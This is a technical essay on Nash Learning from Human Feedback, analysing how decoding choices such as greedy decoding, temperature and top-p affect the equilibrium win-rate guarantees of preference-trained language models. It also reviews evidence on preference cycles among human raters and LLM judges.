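# Decoding Choices and the Equilibrium Guarantees of Preference-Optimized Language Models

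## What does a Nash-trained model guarantee, and about which distribution?

A language model answers a prompt by sampling one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each prompt x, this defines a probability distribution over whole responses y, called the model's policy and written π(y | x). The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. After first training the model on large amounts of text, developers usually train the policy further on human comparisons, in which people pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a reward model, a function that gives each response a single score, and then trains the policy to produce high-scoring responses.

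A single score ranks all responses from worst to best, but a population's preferences may not form such a ranking. Most people may prefer A to B, most B to C, and most C to A, even if each individual's ranking is perfectly consistent. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method, NLHF, that uses pairwise comparisons instead of a score. NLHF treats these comparisons as the payoffs of a game between two policies and trains toward a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In the ideal case, the trained policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy.

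A Nash-trained model's equilibrium guarantee applies to a particular distribution of responses. Users often receive responses from a different distribution, because operators lower the sampling temperature, exclude unlikely tokens, pick the best of several drafts, or add instructions before the user's message. How much of the guarantee still holds depends on exactly what the theorems cover.

### The preference game

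The basic object is a preference model, P(y ≻ y′ | x), the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers response y to response y′ for prompt x. The two directions sum to one, so P(y ≻ y′) = 1 − P(y′ ≻ y), and a response scores 1/2 against itself. (From here on the prompt drops out of the notation wherever one fixed prompt is enough.) The win rate of one policy against another is the average of this probability over responses drawn independently from each:

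P(π ≻ π′) = Σ_y Σ_y′ π(y) · π′(y′) · P(y ≻ y′)

Munos and colleagues look for the policy that does best against its own worst opponent:

π* = arg max over π of [ min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′) ]

The bracketed quantity is the worst-case win rate of π. No policy can push it above 1/2, because the opponent can copy π, and a policy wins exactly half the time against itself. Some policy does attain 1/2, by von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, which lets us swap the maximum and minimum. Call the value of the game v. After the swap, v is the lowest win rate to which an opponent can hold the first player. Because the game is symmetric, the opponent's best guaranteed win rate is also v, so this lowest rate equals 1 − v. Hence v = 1 − v, and v = 1/2.

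This argument depends on averaging over draws. The minimax theorem requires each player to choose from a set closed under mixing, with a payoff linear in each player's mixture. Probability distributions over responses meet these conditions, but single responses do not; in a preference cycle, every response has a rival that most people prefer to it. The argument also assumes that the opponent, even if it knows π* exactly, commits to its own distribution before the response is drawn. An opponent that saw the drawn response first would choose one that beats it.

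When there are many prompts, the argument applies to each one separately. Munos and colleagues average the win rate over a distribution that gives every prompt positive probability. Since an opponent can choose a different response distribution for each prompt, a policy whose worst-case average win rate is 1/2 must also have a worst-case win rate of 1/2 on each prompt.

Other fields studied the equilibrium mixture earlier under different names. Voting theorists call it a maximal lottery, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two are the same for a fixed prompt and a finite set of responses when the game has no penalty term. The maximal lottery is unique for a generic table of preferences, though exact ties can produce several. In the literature on dueling bandits, where an algorithm learns from the outcomes of pairwise contests,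 it is called the von Neumann winner. *Accelerating Nash Learning from Human Feedback via Mirror Prox* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) measures the distance from it with the exploitability gap, which is 1/2 minus the worst-case win rate. A gap of zero means an exact equilibrium, while a gap of 0.1 means that some opponent wins 60% of comparisons.

### Three responses and three types of people

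Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses and three types of people. Type 1 always prefers y2 to y1, type 2 always prefers y1 to y3, and type 3 always prefers y3 to y2. Each type is indifferent on every other pair, which counts as 1/2. Type 1 makes up 1/3 − ε of the population, and the other two types make up 1/3 + ε/2 each. At ε = −0.1, the shares are 43.3%, 28.3% and 28.3%.

The preference for y2 over y1 is then 0.433 from type 1 plus half of the remaining 0.567, or 0.717. The same calculation gives 0.642 for both y1 over y3 and y3 over y2, so the majority preferences form a cycle. The paper's equilibrium formula, (1/3 + ε/2, 1/3 + ε/2, 1/3 − ε), gives the mixture (0.283, 0.283, 0.433).

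| Win rate of | against y1 | against y2 | against y3 | against the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.500 | 0.283 | 0.642 | 0.500 |
| y2 | 0.717 | 0.500 | 0.358 | 0.500 |
| y3 | 0.358 | 0.642 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The last column shows that the mixture is an equilibrium. The entry for y1 is 0.283 × 0.500 + 0.283 × 0.283 + 0.433 × 0.642 = 0.142 + 0.080 + 0.278 = 0.500, and the other two rows work the same way. Every response therefore ties with the mixture on average, and since win rates are linear, so does every distribution over the three responses.

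A response can be the most probable under an equilibrium without being the most popular in any ordinary sense. Here y3 has the largest weight in the mixture, even though y1 wins 64% of comparisons between the two. The size of the majority between y1 and y2 determines y3's weight, because their lopsided result makes both of them riskier to favor. For comparison, the paper's reward-model solution returns y2 every time at any negative ε.

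The guaranteed win rate of at least one half is also an average over the whole population. Against an opponent that always answers y2, the mixture wins only 0.358 of comparisons among type 1 people, who always prefer y2 to y1 and are otherwise indifferent. The other types bring the overall win rate up to at least one half. A large minority can therefore prefer a particular rival most of the time without violating the guarantee.

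### The equilibrium that training aims at

Practical NLHF solves a modified game. Developers want the new policy to stay near a reference policy μ, the model before preference training, partly because the learned preference model is most accurate on the sort of text that μ produces. The modified game therefore charges each player for its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference, KL(π, μ), the average over responses drawn from π of log(π(y)/μ(y)):

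P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π, μ) + τ · KL(π′, μ)

τ sets the strength of the penalty. Munos and colleagues prove that for positive τ this game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, the regularized equilibrium π_τ. The penalty makes each player's payoff strictly concave in their own policy, which rules out the multiple equilibria that ties can produce in the plain game.

Its form follows from a short calculation. At equilibrium π_τ must be the best reply to itself, so it maximizes P(π ≻ π_τ) − τ · KL(π, μ) over all π. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) equal to a constant, which is the condition for a maximum when the probabilities must sum to one, gives P(y ≻ π_τ) − τ · log(π_τ(y)/μ(y)) = constant. Rearranged:

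π_τ(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp( P(y ≻ π_τ) / τ )

The regularized equilibrium π_τ is the reference policy reweighted in favour of responses that do well against π_τ itself. Because π_τ appears in its own definition, the definition gives a condition that π_τ must satisfy but not a method for computing it. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) points out that game theorists call this solution a quantal response equilibrium, a concept originally meant for players who choose better options more often but do not always choose the best.

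In the three-response example, the formula also shows that the penalized solution differs from the plain equilibrium unless the reference policy μ is already that equilibrium. Every response ties with the plain equilibrium, so the exponential factor would be the same for all three, and the formula would return μ unchanged.

What does the penalized equilibrium promise in unpenalized comparisons? By definition it scores at least 1/2 in the penalized game, and moving the penalties to the other side gives, for every opponent π′,

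P(π_τ ≻ π′) ≥ 1/2 − τ · [ KL(π′, μ) − KL(π_τ, μ) ]

Against any opponent that stays as close to the reference as π_τ itself, π_τ has a win rate of at least one half. Opponents farther from the reference can push its win rate below that. In the running example, with a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, solving the fixed-point condition gives a mixture of about (0.269, 0.352, 0.379), and an opponent that always answers y3 holds it to a win rate of 0.488. This is 0.012 below one half, far less than the 0.11 that the inequality permits. Tiapkin and colleagues use the same reasoning to show that with a uniform reference over Y responses, the penalty lowers the win rate by at most τ · log Y.

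The bound permits a much larger loss for real text, because Y is enormous and any particular long response is very unlikely under μ. At τ = 0.008, which Munos and colleagues chose for the NLHF models they compared, the inequality gives no useful lower bound on π_τ's win rate once the opponent's divergence exceeds that of π_τ by 62.5. An opponent that always returns the same summary of just over 60 tokens, each with a probability of around 0.37 under the reference, has a divergence of about that size. The actual loss may be much smaller than the bound permits, as it was with three responses, but the penalized theorem does not guarantee a worst-case win rate of 1/2.

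### What the convergence theorems cover

Older methods for solving such games often converge only on average. In fictitious play, for example, each new policy is a best reply to the uniform mixture of all earlier ones, and the mixture approaches the equilibrium. The final checkpoint alone has no such guarantee, so a developer using this method would have to store every past policy and pick one at random for each response.

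Munos and colleagues designed their algorithm, Nash-MD, to avoid this. Each step first pulls the current policy π_t part of the way back toward the reference by a geometric mixture, proportional to π_t(y)^(1 − ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ), where η is the step size. The new policy is this mixture reweighted by the factor exp(η · P(y ≻ mixture)), which favours responses that beat it. They prove that one step shrinks the divergence from the regularized equilibrium by a factor of 1 − ητ and adds an error of at most 2η². With step sizes that decline as 2/(τ(t + 2)), these errors stay under control, and after T steps

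KL(π_τ, π_T) ≤ 8 / ( τ² (T + 1) )

The bound applies to the last policy, so the guarantee covers a single distribution. It holds only for tabular policies, which store a separate, freely adjustable probability for every response, as neural networks do not. Nash-MD-PG, the version that Munos and colleagues ran on language models, takes one gradient step instead of the full maximization in the theorem. It also forms the geometric mixture one token at a time, and the product of those token-level mixtures generally differs from the mixture over whole responses. Munos and colleagues leave the analysis of that difference to future work.

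Later methods improve the rate. Tiapkin and colleagues prove that the divergence for their algorithm, Nash Mirror Prox, falls geometrically with the number of steps, again in the tabular setting with exact updates. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) gives a convergence guarantee for the game without the penalty, using optimistic multiplicative weights update.

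All of these results take P as given. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that most existing analyses assume a fixed and known preference game. In practice, P is a trained network. The one Munos and colleagues used peaked at about 78% agreement with human ratings on held-out comparisons. If the learned probabilities were off by at most δ on every pair, the true worst-case win rate would be at most δ below the computed one, but an accuracy figure like this does not establish a bound that holds for every pair.

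Munos and colleagues compared fourteen language models on a summarization task, with a larger model, PaLM 2 Large, as the judge. The Nash-MD-PG model with a mixing weight of 0.125 beat all thirteen others, and its lowest win rate was 0.530, with an error margin of 0.023. That is encouraging, but a worst case over thirteen opponents is much weaker than a worst case over all policies, and none of the thirteen had been trained to beat this model.

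### From the trained policy to the deployed sampler

Suppose that training has succeeded and the policy π is an exact equilibrium. Decoding turns π into the text that a user receives. Formally, it is a map D that takes the trained policy and some settings and returns a distribution over responses, q = D(π), called the deployed sampler. *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature* (2026) makes the same separation at the level of tokens, writing p for the model's next-token probabilities and q for the distribution used to sample. If a system draws every token from p unchanged, then q = π. Other common settings make q differ from π.

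Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every step. It returns the same response to a prompt each time, so q puts all its probability on that response.

The sampling temperature T divides the model's logits (the raw scores that it turns into token probabilities) before each draw, which is the same as raising each token probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution, one above 1 flattens it, and greedy decoding is the limit as T goes to zero. *Adaptive Decoding via Latent Preference Optimization* (Dhuliawala, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) describes higher temperatures as giving more creative responses and lower ones as giving more factually accurate responses, so operators have reasons to change T.

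At each step, top-p truncation keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p, and rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. The model cannot generate any response that needs a token outside the set at some step.

Best-of-n reranking draws n complete responses and returns the one that a scorer ranks highest. Unlike the token-level settings, it needs a scorer from outside the policy, so q depends on the scorer as well as on π.

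A system prompt s is text that the operator places before the user's message x. The model then samples from π(y | s, x) instead of π(y | x). Both distributions come from the same network, but π(y | x) alone does not determine π(y | s, x).

The worst-case win rate is a minimum over all opponent distributions, including any that a decoding setting could produce. The guarantee therefore holds whatever decoding settings the opponent uses, and only a change to the model's own distribution can weaken it.

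One general bound covers all of these changes. Define the total variation distance between the trained policy and the deployed sampler as

d(π, q) = ½ · Σ_y | π(y) − q(y) |

This is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, and it lies between 0 and 1. For any opponent π′, the change in win rate is

P(π ≻ π′) − P(q ≻ π′) = Σ_y [ π(y) − q(y) ] · P(y ≻ π′)

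The positive differences in the square brackets sum to d, and the negative ones sum to −d. Each multiplies a number between 0 and 1. The largest possible drop therefore occurs when all the probability that moves comes from responses that always win against π′ and goes to responses that always lose, and then it equals d. Tiapkin and colleagues prove the same inequality as a lemma, in the form ½‖π − π′‖₁. Since it holds for every opponent, it holds for the worst one:

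worst-case win rate of q ≥ worst-case win rate of π − d(π, q)

An exact equilibrium decoded into q thus keeps a worst-case win rate of at least 1/2 − d(π, q).

This bound is the best possible without further knowledge of the preferences. In rock-paper-scissors, where one move always beats the other unless they are the same, the equilibrium plays each move a third of the time. Shifting an amount δ of probability from scissors to rock lowers the win rate against paper by exactly δ. When preferences are less one-sided, the loss is smaller. In the running example, moving 0.05 of probability from y1 to y3 lowers the worst-case win rate by 0.007, to 0.493, while the bound allows a loss of 0.05. The loss is smaller because the derivation actually multiplies d by the spread between the highest and lowest P(y ≻ π′), which is never more than 0.36 in that example.

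For language models, the bound can weaken as responses get longer, because it counts probability over whole responses and small changes per token add up. If a setting shifts at most a fraction δ of the probability at every token, the two distributions can agree on a full response of N tokens with probability at least (1 − δ)^N, so d is at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N. With δ = 0.01, this ceiling passes 1/2 after 69 tokens, fewer than a hundred-word answer contains, and beyond that length the bound permits a worst-case win rate of zero.

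This bound is probably far too pessimistic for most text, because total variation treats two paraphrases as entirely different responses, although people may hardly care which one they get. Suppose responses fall into groups whose members have identical preference probabilities against every response. Because win rates are linear, a decoder that only reshuffles wording within each group leaves them unchanged, while one that moves probability between groups can lower them by up to the amount moved. The relevant distance is therefore between distributions over the groups people distinguish, which token-level calculations can't measure.

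Training error adds to decoding error. By the triangle inequality, d(π_τ, q) is at most d(π_τ, π_T) + d(π_T, q), where π_T is the policy at the end of training. The convergence theorems bound KL divergence, and Pinsker's inequality turns this into a bound on d, which is at most the square root of KL/2. At τ = 0.008, the Nash-MD bound guarantees a training term below 0.05 only after 25 million steps, while the Nash Mirror Prox bound needs about 600 at its largest permitted step size. Munos and colleagues ran their experiments for 10,000 steps, at which point the Nash-MD bound on the divergence is 12.5, too large to imply anything about d. Those were gradient steps on a network, which the theorem does not cover, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale. No theorem bounds the distance between a real trained model and its equilibrium, so that distance has to be measured, even before any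 decoding setting is changed.

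## When is the equilibrium a mixture, so that decoding can break it?

For some prompts, the equilibrium puts all its probability on a single response. Greedy decoding, a lower temperature and top-p truncation all still return that response, so the guarantee holds. They can break the guarantee only on prompts where the equilibrium spreads probability over several responses. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) determines which prompts those are.

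A Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to each other response in a head-to-head comparison. Liu and colleagues assume that no two responses split the population exactly in half. They prove that a pure equilibrium, one that always gives the same response, then exists if and only if there is a Condorcet winner, and that always giving the winner is the only equilibrium. If always giving one response is an equilibrium, its worst-case win rate is 1/2, so no rival beats that response and, without ties, it beats every rival. Conversely, if there is a Condorcet winner, any policy that sometimes gives another response wins less than half of its comparisons against an opponent that always gives the winner, so it is not an equilibrium.

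Without a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium mixes at least three responses. If a policy mixed only A and B, and most people preferred A to B, an opponent could gain an advantage by always answering A. It would tie when the policy returned A and win when the policy returned B. To prevent this, the policy needs a third response that beats A.

Majority preferences always contain a cycle when there is no Condorcet winner, but they can also contain one when there is a winner. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses. Majorities of 51% to 54% prefer y1 to y2, y2 to y3 and y3 to y1, but 51% to 53% of people prefer y4 to each of them, so the equilibrium always returns y4. They also prove that responses fall into ranked tiers. Each tier is either a single response or a set joined in a cycle, and every response beats all those in lower tiers. The equilibrium uses only the top tier, so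 a cycle in a lower tier has no effect on it. If the top tier has three responses, all three get positive probability, but in a larger tier some responses may get none.

Liu and colleagues point out that the no-ties assumption is easy to defend for a panel with an odd number of people, but two wordings of the same answer can be nearly tied. Applying the theorem to groups of interchangeable wordings is safer, as with the total variation bound. An equilibrium that is pure over groups can still vary widely in its wording.

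### How likely is a Condorcet winner?

Liu and colleagues next suppose that m people each rank n responses from best to worst. Each response has a fixed positive weight λ. A person draws a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then draws a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. This is the Luce model, and with equal weights it makes every ranking equally likely. People draw independently of one another, and the weights stay between two positive bounds as n grows. With at least three people, the probability of a Condorcet winner then falls as

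n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉)

up to logarithmic factors, where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. For three people the rate is 1/√n, so having a hundred times as many responses makes a winner about ten times less likely. For an even number of people it is 1/n, and for a large odd number it is close to that. The probability still goes to zero if a small enough minority of the panel has arbitrary rankings. Since a language model can produce an enormous number of responses, Liu and colleagues conclude that equilibria will usually be mixed.

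That conclusion depends on the panel staying small. Under the Luce model, a random person prefers response i to response j with probability λ_i/(λ_i + λ_j), so in a large enough population the response with the highest weight beats all the others, and no cycles remain unless weights tie. The cycles in the theorem come from sampling error, because with few people and very many responses, some rival beats even the best response by chance.

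For example, suppose the best response has weight 1.5 and each of its 1,000 rivals has weight 1, so that 60% of people prefer it to any given rival. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average strays from its expected value, a panel of 500 people fails to give it a majority over a particular rival with probability at most e^(−10), so the chance that it fails to win a majority against at least one of the 1,000 rivals is below 5%. The preference model in NLHF is meant to describe a population, so the large panel is the more relevant case.

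The bounded weights are also a poor fit for factual prompts. If a correct answer has 100 times the weight of each of 10,000 wrong ones, only about 1% of people would rank it first. But for a question such as at what temperature water boils, most people would presumably rank a correct answer first however many wrong ones there were, and any response that more than half of people rank first is a Condorcet winner.

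In a large population, cycles require groups of people with systematically different rankings, like the three types in the example from Munos and colleagues. Liu and colleagues also simulated a case closer to this one, randomly drawing the share of a population that holds each of the six possible rankings of three responses. About 6% of the draws produced a cycle. The shares in real populations are not random, so the frequency of cycles there has to be measured.

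### Measured cycles in people and in judges

There is little human data on this question. Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Kurrild-Klitgaard that found cyclic preferences in real-world data. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes the lack of a curated dataset of intransitive human preferences. There seems to be no published estimate of how often human majorities cycle over language-model responses.

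The large preference datasets do not fill this gap, even though they contain millions of comparisons. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human judgments on answers to about 300,000 questions, or roughly four per question. In the largest of its three sources, which uses votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, a later comment counts as preferred to an earlier one if it has a higher score. Preferences inferred this way follow the order of the scores, so they cannot form a cycle even if the voters' own preferences do.

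In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 independent judgments for each pair of responses to open-ended prompts and found that annotators often disagreed. Disagreement over a pair does not imply a cycle, since a response that wins every comparison by 13 votes to 12 is still a Condorcet winner.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language-model judges have non-transitive preferences. For instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark, a judge compared the responses of three models two at a time. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and the results were averaged, because judges tend to favor a particular position. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, preferences were non-transitive on 4.0% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in quality, and on 8.5% when all three were similar. With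 the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was between 21% and 23% throughout, close to the 25% rate at which random verdicts on three pairs would form a cycle.

Xu and colleagues found no cycles among the 20 models they compared when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions. This averaging hides cycles on individual prompts, which matter here because the equilibrium guarantee has to hold for each prompt separately.

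Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, looked for cycles on individual inputs, using four judges and 30 documents with eight summaries each, which gives 56 triples per document. When judging coherence, the four judges produced cycles in only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples. But across the judges and the four criteria tested, 33% to 67% of documents had at least one cycle, and in the worst case 30% of a document's triples were cyclic.

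Even these figures overstate how often an equilibrium has to mix. A document without a cycle has a Condorcet winner, so at least a third of documents had one under every judge and criterion, and many of the others probably did too. If a document's eight summaries contain exactly one cycle, they form one tier of three and five tiers of one. The tier of three can be in any of six places in the order, and it removes the Condorcet winner only if it is at the top. If all six places were equally likely, five out of six such documents would still have a winner.

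Published rates also differ in what they count. *TrustJudge* (2025) counts a triple as inconsistent if the judge prefers x to y and y to z but calls x and z a tie, or if it calls two of the pairs ties but not the third. Neither pattern is a cycle of majorities. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites earlier work in which ties caused 85% to 90% of transitivity violations. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* reports a rate of just 2% for GPT-4o's graded preferences on one dataset.

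Many of the cycles may be noise. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) summarizes the literature as finding that intransitivity is common and worse with weaker judges, although work cited in *Pair Difficulty Matters* found no steady improvement with capability. *Who can we trust?* (2026) estimated the reliability of several judges on summaries, and its estimates correlated at 0.90 with freedom from cycles. We would expect this if cycles came mostly from judges failing to tell close responses apart. The judges in the studies by Xu and colleagues and by Gupta and Kumar are also well behind today's strongest models, so current cycle rates could be lower.

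A judge's cycles still matter if developers use that judge as the preference model in training, because the equilibrium then depends on the judge's preferences. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* that if people's preferences have a Condorcet winner and the learned model gets the majority right on every pair, the equilibrium is still that winner, however wrong the exact percentages are. But a model is most likely to get the majority wrong on close pairs, and a few such errors among the top responses can create a cycle that people's preferences do not have, or hide one that they do.

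When the responses in a cycle are closely matched, always returning one of them lowers the worst-case win rate only slightly. If each response in a three-way cycle beats the next by 51 to 49, for example, the worst-case win rate is 0.49. The loss is greater in cycles with large majorities, and the rates above do not show how common those are.

### Spread that comes from the penalty

A Nash-trained model can give varied responses even when there is a Condorcet winner, because the penalty keeps it near the reference policy μ. For any two responses, the formula for the regularized equilibrium gives

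π_τ(y) / π_τ(y′) = [ μ(y) / μ(y′) ] · exp( [ P(y ≻ π_τ) − P(y′ ≻ π_τ) ] / τ )

Every response with positive probability under μ keeps some probability under π_τ, and two equally good wordings keep exactly the proportions they had before preference training. At Munos and colleagues' setting of τ = 0.008, one extra percentage point of win rate multiplies a response's odds by e^1.25, or about 3.5. π_τ therefore keeps much of the reference model's variety when responses are close in quality, but almost none when they differ widely.

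If 60% of people prefer y1 to y2 and the reference policy is uniform over the two responses, y1's win rate against any policy is 0.1 higher than y2's. The regularized equilibrium therefore favors y1 over y2 with odds of exp(0.1/τ). At τ = 0.1, it returns y1 73% of the time. At τ = 0.008, it returns y2 about once in 270,000 draws. Liu and colleagues study the limit in which τ goes to zero, where this mixing disappears but mixing forced by a preference cycle remains.

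Decoding affects the two kinds of spread differently. In the example with τ = 0.1, the mixture wins 0.473 of comparisons against an opponent that always answers y1. Greedy decoding always returns y1, which raises the worst-case win rate to 0.5. This improvement depends on the most likely response being the Condorcet winner. If the reference model had made y2 ten times as likely as y1, the regularized equilibrium would return y2 79% of the time, and greedy decoding would lower the worst-case win rate from 0.421 to 0.400.

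We cannot tell these cases apart by looking at a model's samples. Retraining with a smaller τ could in principle distinguish them, because the spread of probability across better and worse responses would shrink, while a mixture forced by a cycle would persist.

### Do trained models mix?

The cleanest experiment is in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025), which argues for the maximal lottery as a training target, partly from voting axioms. Maura-Rivero and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B, a small pretrained model without instruction tuning, to choose a favorite color from red, blue and green. They invented populations with known preferences and sampled 2,048 comparisons from each. They then trained one copy of the model by ordinary RLHF, using the PPO algorithm, and another by Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), which aims at the same equilibrium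 as NLHF.

The cyclic population had three equal groups, whose rankings formed a cycle in which each color beat the next by two to one. SPO converged to a model that returned each color about 33% of the time, as the theory predicts. PPO converged to a model that always returned a single color, which was green in the reported run. Two thirds of this population prefer a particular other color to green, so the PPO model's worst-case win rate is 1/3.

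In another population, two out of five people ranked red first, then green, then blue, and the other three ranked blue first, then red, then green. SPO put nearly all its probability on blue, the Condorcet winner, whereas it had mixed when the preferences formed a cycle. PPO put nearly all its probability on red, which has the best average rank.

This experiment shows that gradient training of a real network can find a mixed equilibrium, but the case is easy. The answers are single words, and the symmetric cycle makes the target uniform, which a policy could also reach without learning any preference among the answers. An asymmetric cycle, whose equilibrium has unequal weights, would be a harder test. The experiment also provides little evidence about a model choosing among thousands of possible paragraphs.

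For longer responses, the evidence comes from general-purpose models and concerns similarity rather than equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts, at temperature 1 with top-p set to 0.9. They converted the responses to vectors with an embedding model and measured the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction. The average similarity within a model's responses to a prompt exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, whereas randomly paired responses from the whole pool scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Even at temperature 2 with min-p sampling, which removes relatively unlikely tokens, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8.

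Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, got nearly the same number from newer models, an average within-model similarity of 0.805 over 15 models and 12 topics. They dispute what it means because randomly paired responses mostly answer different prompts, which makes almost any two answers to the same prompt look similar by comparison. They instead measured pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real concentration remains after the correction.

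Schaeffer and colleagues' content labels are more useful here than their similarity scores, because preferences are more likely to depend on a response's idea than on its embedding. They used a language model to label what each of 750 metaphors compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, and in 85.1% of those that committed to a single metaphor. However, time was one of the least varied topics. Across all twelve topics, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the responses that the labeler could classify. These percentages pool responses from 15 models, so an individual model's responses may be more or less concentrated.

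It is unclear how much of this concentration comes from preference training. The samples come from finished models, with no matched samples from before preference training, and there is no sign that these models were trained toward a Nash equilibrium. Liu and colleagues cite work by Xiao and colleagues showing that RLHF without enough regularization can collapse toward a preferred response, and the PPO color model is a small example of this. Top-p truncation also removed unlikely tokens before similarity was measured, so the trained policies may be somewhat more varied than the samples suggest.

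Suppose, nevertheless, that a Nash-trained policy gives one response, or one group of interchangeable wordings, with probability w close to 1. If the policy is an exact equilibrium, it wins at least half of its comparisons against any rival y′. The other responses can contribute at most 1 − w to that win rate, so the main response y must satisfy

w · P(y ≻ y′) + (1 − w) ≥ 1/2, and hence P(y ≻ y′) ≥ 1 − 1/(2w)

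When the main response has equilibrium weight w = 0.85, its win rate against any rival is at least 0.41, and at w = 0.95 it is at least 0.47. The main response in a highly concentrated equilibrium is therefore close to being a Condorcet winner, and a decoder that always returns it loses little of the equilibrium's guarantee.

The policy might instead be concentrated because training missed the equilibrium. If it returns its main response 95% of the time, and 60% of people prefer some rival to that response, its win rate against the rival is at most 0.95 × 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.43, even when users receive unmodified samples. Greedy decoding would lower this to 0.40, but most of the shortfall from one half was there before decoding. A similarity score would look the same in both cases. Telling them apart would require having people compare the model's most common response to a prompt with its strongest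 rivals.

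## What does greedy decoding keep and what does it lose?

Greedy decoding gives the same answer to a prompt every time. Developers may want this because it makes outputs easy to reproduce, but it rules out sampling from a mixture of answers. In the example with three responses and three types of people, the equilibrium returns y1, y2 and y3 with probabilities 0.283, 0.283 and 0.433. A decoder that picks the most likely response always returns y3. Since 64% of people prefer y1 to y3, this decoder has a win rate of 0.358 against an opponent that always answers y1, while the mixture would have a win rate of 0.500. These figures are calculated from an invented population.

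No single response has a better worst-case win rate than y3. Always answering y2 has the same one, and always answering y1 has a lower one, 0.283. In any three-way cycle, the equilibrium probability of a response is proportional to the margin between the other two, which is how far the majority's share exceeds one half. Here the margin is 0.217 between y1 and y2 and 0.142 for the other two pairs, so y3 gets 43% of the probability. The most likely response is always the one outside the most lopsided comparison, so it never loses by the largest margin.

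Greedy decoding can have a worst-case win rate of 0. Suppose everyone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, as in rock-paper-scissors. Greedy decoding always returns the same response, and one of the other two always beats it. Nobody with a consistent ranking could hold these preferences, but a language-model judge can produce them.

When there are only three responses and each person ranks them consistently, greedy decoding keeps a worst-case win rate above 1/4. A consistent person agrees with at most two of the three majority preferences in a cycle, so the three majorities sum to at most 2. Suppose the most likely response loses to its rival by a majority of m, which makes its worst-case win rate 1 − m. One of the other two comparisons is the most lopsided of the three, so its majority is at least m, and the last majority exceeds 1/2. Therefore 2m + 1/2 < 2, which gives m < 3/4.

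With more responses, even that floor disappears. Take ten people and ten responses arranged in a circle, where person k ranks response k first, response k + 1 second, and so on around the circle. By symmetry, returning each response a tenth of the time is an equilibrium, and it wins half of its comparisons against any opponent. But nine of the ten people prefer each response to the next one, so a model that always returns the same response wins only 10% of its comparisons against the response before it. With n people and n responses, that share is 1/n.

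### What a single response inherits

Greedy decoding keeps the equilibrium properties that hold for every response with positive probability under an exact equilibrium π*. These properties all follow from the fact that each such response wins exactly half of its comparisons against π*. No response can win more than half, because an opponent could then use it to beat π*. But π* wins exactly half of its comparisons against itself, and this win rate is an average over the responses it returns, so none of them can win less than half.

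This makes the loss from greedy decoding easy to miss in testing. If a model is at an exact equilibrium, its greedy answers win half the time against ordinary samples from the same model. The loss appears only against a well-chosen rival, such as y1 in the running example.

If no two responses tie, the equilibrium puts probability only on responses in what voting theorists call the Smith set, the smallest non-empty set of responses whose members all beat every response outside it. Greedy decoding therefore also returns a response from this set, and it returns the Condorcet winner when there is one.

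Shi and colleagues examine how much this property depends on exact percentages. They replace the payoff P in the game with Ψ(P), where Ψ is some continuous function, and prove that the equilibrium always stays in the Smith set if and only if

Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for every t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) whenever t < 1/2

The equilibrium therefore stays in the Smith set even if the preference model's estimates of majority sizes are wrong, provided that the model gets the direction of each majority right and treats the two sides of each comparison symmetrically. These errors can still change which member of the set is most likely. If the model put the majority for y2 over y1 at 63% instead of 72% and got the other pairs right, y3's probability would fall to 0.31, and y1 and y2 would tie for first place at 0.34. A decoder that then returned y1 would have a true worst-case win rate of only 0.283.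 Smith set membership does not prevent this, because all three responses are in the set.

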